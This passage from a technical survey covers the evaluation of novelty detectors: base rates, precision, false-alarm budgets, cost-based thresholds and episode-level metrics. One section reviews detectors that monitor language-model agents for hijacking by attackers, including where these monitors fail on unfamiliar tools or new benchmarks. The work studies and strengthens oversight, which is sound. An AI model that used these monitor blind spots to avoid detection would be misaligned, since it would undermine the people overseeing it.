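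*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) instead measures precision on the inputs a detector accepts, as AUPR-In does. When 0.1 percent of inputs are novel, a detector that accepts everything scores 99.9 percent on that measure.

### The false-alarm rate that a target precision requires

Solving the formula for F gives the highest false-alarm rate compatible with a target precision P:

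F = D × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

If 0.1 percent of inputs are novel and a detector catches 95 percent of them, its false positive rate F must be no higher than 0.095 percent to reach 50 percent precision. That is about one fiftieth of the usual 5 percent. The limit is 0.38 percent for 20 percent precision and 0.011 percent for 90 percent precision.

Few detectors can reach such rates and still catch 95 percent of outliers. If ID and outlier scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, catching 95 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.095 percent takes an AUROC of 0.9996. Raising a weaker detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more outliers. How many more can differ greatly between detectors with the same AUROC, such as the wide and narrow detectors described earlier, which both score 0.91. At a base rate of 0.1 percent and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, precision is 1.5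 percent for the wide detector and 1.2 percent for the narrow one. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, the wide detector catches about four times as many outliers as the narrow one, and precision rises to 32 percent for the wide detector and 10 percent for the narrow one.

An operator can also raise the base rate of novel inputs by choosing which inputs the detector checks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation, suggests checking only at high-value decision points. For a novelty detector, the equivalent might be to check only images from a newly installed camera.

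### How many clean inputs it takes to confirm the rate

An evaluator who claims a false-alarm rate below 0.095 percent needs enough clean inputs to support the claim. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no alarm in n clean inputs is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

If the detector raises no alarms on about 3,150 clean inputs, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its false alarm rate is below F = 0.095 percent. The same claim requires about 5,000 inputs if there is one alarm and about 6,600 if there are two. The evaluator should choose the number of inputs in advance, because adding more until the result is good enough invalidates the confidence level.

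A good detector can easily fail the smallest version of this test, which allows no alarms on 3,150 inputs. A detector whose actual alarm rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of passing. A larger test, with about 20,400 inputs and up to 12 alarms allowed, gives the same 95 percent confidence, and this detector passes it about 80 percent of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the sizes of several common test sets in their paper on outlier exposure. The table shows what we could conclude from each one if the detector raised no alarms on it. The last column assumes that 0.1 percent of inputs are novel and that the detector catches 95 percent of them.

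| Clean test set | Inputs | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible | Precision this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 500 | 0.60% | 14% |
| SST (film reviews) | 2,210 | 0.14% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 0.030% | 76% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26,032 | 0.012% | 89% |

The two text sets are too small to support a claim of 50 percent precision, even if the detector makes no errors on them. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, supporting that claim takes about 31,500 clean inputs, more than any of the four sets contains.

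These inputs only check a threshold that someone has already set. Setting the threshold accurately for a target rate of 0.095 percent takes about 53,000 other clean inputs, based on the previous section's rule of dividing 50 by the target rate.

Outliers among the supposedly clean inputs also matter more when novel inputs are rare. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found 655 outliers in ImageNet's validation images, which would make a perfect detector appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent, 14 times the limit of 0.095 percent. Before using a test set to claim that a detector meets such a limit, the evaluator should examine every supposedly clean input that raised an alarm. Removing only the flagged outliers makes the measured rate slightly too low, because any outliers the detector missed are still counted as clean, but they are so few that the error is small.

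### Reweighting a test set

Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five in-distribution inputs in all their experiments, a base rate of 16.7 percent. At that base rate, a detector with a 95 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a precision of 79 percent. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, its precision is 1.9 percent. Base rates are also high in tests from related fields. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failed runs has a precision of at least 97 percent on a pool where 87 percent of runs fail, but an estimated 6 percent where 1 percent fail.

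The evaluator can correct for this without a new test set. D and F each describe one class, so they can stay as measured while the base rate of the intended use goes into the formula for precision. The result, prevalence-weighted precision, assumes that the outliers and ordinary inputs in the test resemble those in use and that only their proportions differ.

Weighting keeps all the outliers in the test. The alternative is to discard outliers until the mixture matches the base rate. With 10,000 clean inputs and a base rate of 0.1 percent, that would leave about ten outliers, and the measured detection rate would depend on which ten they were.

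AUPR can be weighted in the same way. At each threshold, the evaluator replaces the measured precision with the weighted one and then adds up the terms as before:

weighted AUPR = Σ (D_k − D_(k−1)) × precision(D_k, F_k, π)

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) calls this kind of correction "calibration" to a reference base rate. It recommends choosing the reference carefully, because the choice can change which classifier looks best.

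In the earlier example with five ID and five OOD images, AUPR-Out was 0.853 at the test's base rate of 50 percent. With the threshold set at each outlier's score in turn, the detection rates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the false-alarm rates are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. AUPR-Out changes as follows when these rates are weighted to lower base rates.

| Base rate | Weighted AUPR |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.853 |
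| 10% | 0.555 |
| 1% | 0.419 |
| 0.1% | 0.402 |

The value levels off at 0.40 because two of the five outliers score above every ID image. Precision at their scores is 1 at any base rate, since the measured false-alarm rate there is zero. But with only five ID images, the true rate could be as high as 45 percent. If it were 1 percent at the second outlier's score, precision there would be about 4 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent.

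Larger tests have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a detector tested on 10,000 clean inputs catches half the outliers before its first false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, that false alarm lowers the weighted precision from 100 to 83 percent. A weighted AUPR at a very low base rate therefore depends on a few clean inputs, and the evaluator should report a confidence interval with it.

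### AUROC or AUPR

Many researchers believe that AUPR is the better metric when positives are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues report it because it "takes the base rate of anomalies into account", but the base rate it reflects is the one in the test set. Their test set had one anomaly for every five in-distribution inputs, and on it the softmax baseline for CIFAR-100 had an AUPR of 30.1 percent. A random ranking would score about 16.7 percent, because a random classifier's AUPR equals the share of positives (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022).

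*Metrics reloaded* shows why AUPR appeals to people who look for rare events. In a simulation with few positives, a classifier has an AUROC of 0.95, which suggests near-perfect separation, but an average precision (AUPR computed as a sum) of only 0.32.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general preference. They derive a formula for each metric as an average over the scores t of the positive inputs. With outliers as the positives, F(t) as the false-alarm rate at threshold t, and A(t) as the share of all inputs flagged there, the formulas are:

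AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/A(t)

In the ten-image example, the F values average 0.16, so AUROC is 0.84. The A values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the F/A ratios average 0.294, so AUPR is 1 − 0.5 × 0.294 = 0.853. Both results match the earlier calculations.

AUPR is especially sensitive to false alarms among the most novel-looking inputs because it divides by A(t), which is small at high thresholds. In the example, an ID image scoring 0.70 ranks just above an outlier scoring 0.60, and another ID image scoring 0.35 ranks just above an outlier scoring 0.30. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, but AUPR rises by 0.050 for the upper pair and 0.024 for the lower pair. When AUPR is weighted to a base rate of 1 percent, the gains are 0.194 and 0.005.

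McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the use. If misses are very harmful, the mistakes that matter are outliers with low scores, and AUPR gives those little weight however rare outliers are. If false alarms are more harmful, as they may be when staff can check only the top few inputs, AUPR is the more suitable of the two. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that authors often made the general claim without a citation, or cited papers that don't argue for it.

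They also object that optimizing for AUPR can favor groups with higher base rates. They simulated one group with 5 percent positives and another with 1 percent, and repeatedly chose small changes in the ranking that raised the overall AUPR. Performance improved mainly in the group with more positives, and in one version of the simulation it got worse in the other group. A hospital that tuned a novelty detector on pooled images from two scanners could see the same effect if one scanner produced most of the outliers.

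*Resolving power* (2023) notes another drawback of AUPR, which is that the measured precision-recall curve is imprecise when samples are small and positives are rare. The same paper explains that AUROC and AUPR rank two detectors alike when one detector's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere, so the choice of metric matters only when the curves cross. In that case, an operator who knows the base rate can choose better by comparing the detectors' precision and detection rate at the thresholds they would use than by relying on either metric.

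### Two studies from September 2026

Two recent studies show what happens when someone applies a result measured at one base rate to a setting with a different one. Neither tests novelty detectors, but the arithmetic is the same.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested a rule for finding economic announcements in the prices of stock-index futures. The rule classified a time window as containing an announcement if the price moved sharply within two minutes. Official calendars showed which windows contained one, so the researchers could count the false alarms. They ran the rule on three pools of candidate windows.

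| Pool | Windows | Share with a real announcement | Accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank meeting days | 140 | 100% | 126 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month | 200 | 82% | 122 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 0.183 |

Someone who had validated the rule on the first two pools would have expected a precision of 0.955 on the third, the average of the first two. The formula predicts 0.177, close to the measured 0.183. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because Huang and colleagues used the detection rate measured on the third pool itself. With the average detection rate from the other two pools, the formula gives 0.20, which is still much closer to the measured precision than 0.955.

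The rule had a false-alarm rate of about 36 percent. Its programmers had compared the two-minute price move with the typical one-second move, so a threshold that looked strict was very loose. Every window in the first pool contained an announcement, so testing on that pool could not reveal the mistake. In a simulation where 2 percent of windows contained an event, this rule had a precision of 0.053, while a correctly scaled rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent had a precision of 0.882.

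The other study, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026), tested an ensemble of detectors of AI-generated images against its best single member on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. Both classified 94.7 percent of the images correctly, but the single detector missed 9.9 percent of the generated faces and flagged 0.7 percent of the real ones, while the ensemble missed 4.0 percent and flagged 6.6 percent.

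| Share of generated images | Single detector's precision | Ensemble's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.936 |
| 1% | 0.565 | 0.128 |
| 0.1% | 0.114 | 0.014 |

If 1 percent of inputs were novel, nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alarms would be false, so Singh and colleagues favour the single detector. They call 1 percent a plausible rate for a general stream of images, but did not measure it.

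The single detector's 0.7 percent false-alarm rate comes from only seven false alarms. The actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 percent, so at a 1 percent base rate its precision would be between 0.39 and 0.76. Even the lower figure is well above the ensemble's precision. The real and generated faces had different JPEG compression, so the detectors may have partly separated them by compression. Both detectors used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold would have reduced the ensemble's false alarms.

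Among 100,000 images, 1,000 of them generated, the ensemble detects 59 more generated images than the single detector but raises about 5,840 more false alarms, or about 99 for each extra detection. It could still be the better choice if missing a generated image does more harm than 99 false alarms.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for setting any detector's threshold. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm compared with catching the input. With M as the miss rate, the average cost per input at threshold λ is:

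cost(λ) = (1 − π) × F(λ) × C_F + π × M(λ) × C_M

For a single input x, let g(x) be the density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the ideal OOD score given by Paplhám and colleagues. The odds that x is novel are g(x) × π/(1 − π). Flagging x costs C_F if it is ordinary, and letting it pass costs C_M if it is novel. Flagging is therefore cheaper when the odds are greater than C_F/C_M, which means:

g(x) > (C_F/C_M) × (1 − π)/π

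If 0.1 percent of inputs are novel and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 1, so the system should flag any input that is more typical of outliers than of ordinary inputs. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 100, and the system should flag only very clear cases.

Paplhám and colleagues write the goal more briefly, as minimising c₁ × F + c₂ × M. The weights must include the base rate, so c₁ = (1 − π)C_F and c₂ = πC_M. An evaluator who uses the raw costs as weights in effect assumes that half of all inputs are novel.

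In practice g(x) is unknown, but an evaluator can use the measured error rates to calculate the loss at every threshold and choose the threshold where it is lowest. The table shows the results for a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores with equal spreads. The system receives 10,000 inputs a day, 10 of them novel, and one false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

| Cost of a miss | Best false-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Novel inputs caught | Precision | Daily cost | Daily cost without a detector |
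|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% | 8 | 2.1 | 20% | 88 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 157 | 5.7 | 3.5% | 588 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 1,224 | 8.8 | 0.7% | 2,447 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 4,311 | 9.8 | 0.2% | 5,875 | 100,000 |

When a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold produces more than 1,200 false alarms a day and has a precision below 1 percent. A stricter threshold with a 0.095 percent false-alarm rate would be as bad as about 7,800 false alarms a day, because it would miss nearly eight of the ten novel inputs. In the first row, the detector saves so little that the cost of installing it could easily outweigh the benefit. In the last row, the relevant comparison is with having a person check every input, which is equivalent to 9,990 false alarms a day.

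A quicker check is to divide the false alarms by the catches. The detector in the first example raises 500 false alarms for 9.5 catches, or about 53 for each. Although 98 percent of its alarms are false, it is better than no detector if a miss does more harm than 53 false alarms. In a clinic where a doctor needs a minute to check each alarm, checking them would take more than eight hours a day, or about 53 minutes per novel image caught. That may be acceptable if the images it catches would otherwise lead to wrong diagnoses. The same rates would be unacceptable in a car that brakes at each alarm.

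These calculations assume that every alarm costs the same and that people keep responding to them. When precision is very low, people may stop responding, as Axelsson worried. If staff dismiss half of the alarms without looking, the effective detection rate is halved, and the calculated threshold is no longer the best. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring the signals, which makes the system useless.

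Franc and colleagues extend the cost rule to include the classifier's ordinary mistakes. If r(x) is the classifier's expected loss on x as an ID input, the best rule rejects x when:

r(x) + C_M × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > C_F

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer on an ID input, 0.2 for a needless rejection and 10 for a missed outlier, and 0.1 percent of inputs are outliers. If the classifier has no chance of being wrong on an ID input, the system should reject the input only when g(x) exceeds about 20. If that chance is 15 percent, a g(x) of 5 is enough, and above 20 percent the system should reject the input whatever the value of g(x). When outliers are rare, most rejections can therefore be due to uncertainty about the classifier's answer.

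This rule is a reason to use two scores, one for novelty and one for the chance of error. On synthetic data, Franc and colleagues compared a detector that combined two such scores with a single-score detector, both with an AUROC of 0.88. Under the same limits on the two rejection rates, the classifier got 13.3 percent of the accepted ID inputs wrong with the combined scores and 15.7 percent with the single score.

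### When nobody knows the base rate

Measured rates of novel inputs in deployed systems are hard to find. Axelsson assumed his rate because real figures on intrusions were scarce, and he called for measurements. Abbasi and colleagues use rates from 1 to 10 percent, and the lower end depends on the size of their test pools. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* states that base rates are rarely known precisely and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. In its example, a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6 percent when 1 percent of interactions are attacks. By the same formula, precision falls to 8.3 percent when 0.1 percent of interactions are attacks.

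The 1.3 percent outlier rate in ImageNet's validation images was measured, but the dataset's makers tried to exclude such images, so the rate is little evidence of how often a camera on a road would capture outliers.

An operator can estimate the base rate by labelling a random sample of incoming inputs. If 10,000 labelled inputs include 10 novel ones, the true base rate is probably between 0.05 and 0.18 percent. The detector in the first example would then have a precision between 0.9 and 3.4 percent. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain no novel inputs more than a third of the time.

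Counting alarms takes less effort but doesn't work when novel inputs are rare. The detector raises about 500 alarms a day with no novel inputs and 509 with ten, but the daily count varies by about 22 either way by chance.

An average base rate can also hide bursts of novel inputs. If a faulty lens makes every image novel on one day in a thousand, the average base rate is 0.1 percent, but alarms on that day are correct and alarms on all other days are false. An operator who expects novel inputs to come in bursts should watch for jumps in the number of alarms.

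### A procedure for reporting precision

1. Decide what counts as one input, such as an image, a patient or a video frame. An error rate per frame doesn't give the chance of a false alarm over a whole journey.
2. Write down a low, a middle and a high estimate of the base rate, with the reason for each. Use separate estimates for places or cameras that differ.
3. Calculate precision for all three, using the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs from the place of use and the detection rate for each kind of outlier.
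4. Convert the results to correct alarms, false alarms and misses per day, which staff can compare with the time they have.
5. Ask the people responsible how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and find the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If they cannot agree on a number, show the thresholds for several.
6. Test the chosen threshold on clean inputs that played no part in setting it. Report the number of inputs, the number of alarms and the highest false-alarm rate that the result leaves plausible.
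7. State the base rate next to every AUPR, including those copied from other papers.
8. After installation, replace the estimates from step 2 with the rate found in the labelled random samples.

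## Testing detectors on agents that act over many steps

Each action by a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that uses tools changes its surroundings and so affects what it observes next, whereas the detector's alarms in an image test have no effect on which picture comes next. A small fault can therefore carry an agent step by step into situations far from its training data, which a detector would notice easily but perhaps too late.

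Some faults don't show in any single observation. If a robot's sensor readings arrive ten steps late, each reading looks ordinary, and only a comparison with the robot's recent actions reveals the problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors robots for two such faults. A robot's planned movements may change erratically from one moment to the next, or the robot may stall or drift without getting closer to finishing its task.

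### False alarms add up over an episode

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. If a detector checks every step, with a false-alarm rate of F per step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of T steps is:

per-episode false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F)^T

If a detector has a false alarm rate of 1 percent per step and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, in 100 steps and 99 percent in 500. Keeping that chance at 5 percent over 100 steps requires a false alarm rate of about 0.05 percent per step.

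Steps are rarely independent in practice, because successive observations resemble each other. An odd-looking observation is usually followed by others, so false alarms come in runs. The table gives the share of 100-step episodes with at least one false alarm when 1 percent of steps raise one and runs start at random.

| Average length of a run of false alarms | Episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|
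| 1 step (independent) | 63% |
| 5 steps | 19% |
| 20 steps | 6% |
| Whole episode | 1% |

The detector flags an average of one step per episode in every row, so an evaluator can't work out from the rate per step alone how often the detector will interrupt a normal run.

Measuring the per-episode false-alarm rate directly is better. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which concerns robot monitors, defines the detection time as the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. The false-alarm rate is then the share of successful episodes with a finite detection time. To set a threshold for this rate, the evaluator can take the highest score in each clean episode and use those maxima as the clean inputs in the usual threshold formula, so that each episode counts as one input however many steps it has. With 30 clean episodes and a 5 percent target, the threshold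 is the highest of the 30 maxima. The false-alarm rate then averages 3.2 percent over possible sets of 30 episodes, but for one particular set it could reach 12 percent.

Two refinements reduce false alarms from brief or predictable changes in the score. *OGAM* (2026), which monitors whether a robot attends to the right object, stops the robot only if the warning signal lasts three seconds. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the episode, because scores also vary during normal operation.

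### Measuring how late an alarm comes

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm. The reported delay depends on how missed faults are counted. *Progress Probes P²* averages detection time over only the failed episodes in which the monitor fired, and counts from the start of the episode. *OOD-RL-Bench*, the benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, counts from the start of the fault and gives a missed fault the longest possible delay.

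Suppose ten episodes each continue for 100 steps after a fault. Detector A catches two of the faults after 5 steps and misses the other eight. Detector B catches all ten after 30 steps. If the average delay leaves out misses, it is 5 steps for A and 30 for B. If each miss counts as 100 steps, A's average is 81 and B's is still 30.

Delay also means little without the false-alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero.

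### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew built *OOD-RL-Bench* to test detectors on records of an agent acting. Their first experiment uses LunarLander, a simple simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. At each step the agent receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses one of four actions. The agent had already learned to land well, and the researchers kept it unchanged throughout the experiment.

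They fitted eight detectors on 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps. For each of nine faults they then recorded 20 more flights, with the fault starting at step 166 and lasting to the end. Five of the faults alter the recorded observations after the flight:

- Random noise on every reading
- Readings that drop to zero
- Readings shuffled in time
- A sudden shift in the range of all readings
- Readings that arrive late

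The other four act during the flight, so the agent responds to their effects. In one, the engine control sticks. In another, each change in the lander's state is larger than it should be, as if its weight or engine power had changed. The last two do the same, but one applies only when the main engine fires and the other grows over 200 steps.

The split matters because the five recorded faults were added to the records after the agent had flown on correct readings. The test therefore leaves out the bad decisions that a real sensor fault would cause.

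The dynamics-model detector uses several neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions. The time-series detector summarises a moving window of recent steps with statistics such as averages, slopes and ranges. The Lyapunov detector finds a stretch of a clean flight that resembles the current flight and measures how fast the two move apart.

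### Comparing scores at the same time step

Comparing scores from before and after the fault at step 166 is misleading if scores also rise during normal flights. For example, a useless detector could score each step by its number, giving step 1 a score of 1, step 2 a score of 2, and so on. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1.0 because every step after the fault would outrank every step before it.

Mittag and colleagues ran a null test to check whether detectors were responding to the time elapsed in a flight rather than to faults. They took flights without faults, labelled every step after 166 as anomalous, and computed the AUROC, which should have been about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector scored 0.812. It had averaged 0.901 on the faulty flights, so most of its apparent skill came from telling late steps from early ones. Five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the null test.

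The remedy is to compare each faulty step with the same step of a clean flight that starts from the same random seed. The step-counting detector then gives both steps the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC falls to 0.539, and the dynamics-model detector's falls from 0.935 to 0.874. A cruder correction, subtracting the null score and adding 0.5, would have put the dynamics-model detector below 0.80. Mittag and colleagues recommend it only as a diagnostic.

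The same artefact can exaggerate the benefit of a design choice. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a pilot that compared steps within episodes, giving the detector the agent's actions would have appeared to help about ten times as much as it did in the main experiment.

A detector can also score well just by tracking episode length. In a set of simulated robot runs from *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), all 262 failures ended at the 220-step time limit. A score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.0). A monitor that measures how long the robot arm has gone without moving much had an AUROC of 0.979 on full episodes but 0.637 on only an early part of each.

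### Good ranking and slow alarms

The next table gives averages over the nine faults. AUROC comes from the same-step comparison. The third column is the false-alarm rate per step at a threshold that catches 95 percent of faulty steps. The delay has a maximum of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 5% misses | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
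| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The dynamics-model detector was best at ranking faulty steps above clean ones, but it took more than five times as long as the time-series detector to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to the detector's threshold, which was the highest score on held-out clean steps. Faulty steps often scored higher than the matching clean steps but stayed below the threshold until late in the flight.

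Most of the other detectors instead set their thresholds at a high percentile of clean scores, so the delays don't come from equally strict thresholds. A 99th-percentile threshold would flag about five steps in every clean 500-step flight, and an operator who wanted few interrupted flights would have to raise it. The 49.2-step figure may therefore be too optimistic for that operator. A fair comparison would first set every detector to the same false-alarm rate per episode.

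Four of the five recorded faults were easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.997 for the best detector and delays below one step, but the fifth was harder.

| Fault | Best-ranking detector | AUROC | Delay | Fastest detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck engine control | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 32.1 |
| Larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297.3 | Time series | 0.899 | 26.9 |
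| Gradually larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326.1 | Time series | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Late readings | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 322.8 | Time series | 0.533 | 72.6 |
| Larger movements with main engine only | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334.0 | Cumulative sum | 0.470 | 145.9 |

In the last row, the dynamics-model detector never raised an alarm, since its average delay equals the maximum. The fastest detector in that row ranked steps slightly worse than chance, so its alarms were probably not responses to the fault. In the first row, the kernel-density detector, which flags states that were rare in the clean flights, reacted to the unusual places where the lander ended up and gave no information about the engine control.

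AUROC also depends on how severe the fault is. The 0.927 in the second row comes from a fault that made movements 2.2 times as large. When movements were only 15 percent larger, the AUROC fell to 0.608.

This test is also small and artificial, with one simple environment, one trained agent and faults the researchers invented. Each flight is anomalous for two-thirds of its length, so a detector has far more time to react than it would to a fault lasting ten steps. The faults always start at the same point in the flight, so the test doesn't cover faults at take-off or near the ground. The eight detectors may well rank differently elsewhere, but the null test and the same-step comparison apply to any agent.

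### Detectors of hijacked language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can sometimes divert an agent from the user's request, and researchers have built detectors that look for signs of this in the record of tool calls. Abbasi and colleagues tested several, most of which learn from labelled examples of attacked and harmless sessions. The results show how an agent detector's score can change with the test conditions, but they are not evidence of how well a novelty detector would do, because these are trained attack detectors.

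The training data came from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions with 103 tools. The detectors scored each session after it had ended, so the study does not measure detection delay. The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80 percent of the attacked training sessions. AlignmentCheck, the last detector in the table, is a published prompt for having a language model judge whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request. It needs no training, and the researchers ran it on an openly available model with its own decision rule.

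| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (length, variety of tools and so on) | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

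At a 2 percent attack rate, the second detector raises about 12 false alerts for each true one. Its precision is 11.7 percent if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, and 3.9 percent if they are all sessions the benchmark includes because they are hard to tell from attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues then hid tool names during the test to imitate an agent with new tools. When every tool was unfamiliar, the recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 percent. The behaviour detector ignores tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830, and it went from worst to best of the first three. The rankings switched when roughly half of the tool calls used a familiar tool.

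The network failed because it had one input for "unknown tool" that never occurred in training, so its response to that input was arbitrary. When the researchers hid a random fifth of tool names during training, its AUROC with no familiar tools was 0.794, and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5 and 7 percent. A detector can also receive novel inputs, so an evaluator should test how it responds to them.

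The last test used a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which has recorded sessions of five commercial models. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on it, which is about chance. The same designs trained on AgentDojo scored between 0.74 and 0.996 on other AgentDojo tasks, so they were able to learn that benchmark. The text detector, nearly perfect on AgentDrift, had learned wording left by the program that generated the AgentDrift sessions, much as an image detector can learn the style of a dataset.

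AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930, but its precision at a 2 percent attack rate would be only 9.6 percent. With a commercial model in place of the open one, it raised false alarms on 3.8 percent of harmless AgentDojo sessions and 31.3 percent of harmless AgentDrift sessions, so even an untrained monitor needs testing on local data before anyone relies on its alerts. The AgentDojo figures come from 392 harmless sessions and may favour AlignmentCheck, because its developers had evaluated the prompt on the same benchmark.

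### Scoring the agent's result after it asks for help

For an acting agent, an evaluator can let the alarm take effect and measure what happens. If the alarm hands control to a person, a suitable score for one episode is:

score = return − c_h × help − c_f × failure

The return is the total reward the agent earns for the task, help is the number of times it requests help (or the number of steps under outside control), and failure is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator sets the penalties for help and failure and averages the score over many episodes. If the return already falls when the agent fails, c_f should cover only the harm not already reflected in the return.

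Suppose a success adds 10 points, a failure subtracts 20, and without help the agent fails in 20 of 100 episodes. Help always prevents failure. A detector triggers help in 30 episodes, including 15 of the 20 that would have failed.

| Rule | Requests | Failures | Score if help costs 1 | Score if help costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask in 30 random episodes | 30 | 14 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
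| Ask when the detector alarms | 30 | 5 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The detector is worth having only when help is fairly expensive. If help is cheap, asking every time is better.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark that uses a score of this type. A "novice" agent trained on easier tasks has to do unfamiliar ones, and at each step it can hand control to an expert program or take it back. Each step of help lowers the score by α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 over 100 steps and α is 0.4, a step of help lowers the score by 0.04. A novice that earns 4 alone scores 4. If it earns 9 with 30 steps of help, it scores 7.8, while leaving every step to the expert scores 6. Because help is a bigger burden for some users than for others, the researchers vary α and report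 the area under the curve of score against α. Failure lowers the score only through lost reward.

The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods that used the novice's own confidence in its actions did significantly better than Deep SVDD, an out-of-distribution detector, in 10 of the 19. Deep SVDD was the only such detector tested, so this is weak evidence about out-of-distribution detection in general.

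Danesh and colleagues had to choose each method's settings without access to the expert or the unfamiliar tasks, so they trained a weaker copy of the novice on fewer tasks and had the real novice play the expert. Choosing settings under the true test conditions instead improved results only a little in most environments. However, the researchers did need to know how well the novice performed on the test tasks, and they left out environments where they could not make a suitable weaker copy. They also note that a simulated expert with a fixed penalty for its use may differ from a person, whose time is more valuable on some occasions than on others.

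*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) instead scores the precision and recall of a language-model agent's questions to a human. Training on a reward derived from these scores improved them on held-out tasks, and the share of tasks completed also rose. In other settings, better predictions have not led to better results.

### When acting on an alarm does harm

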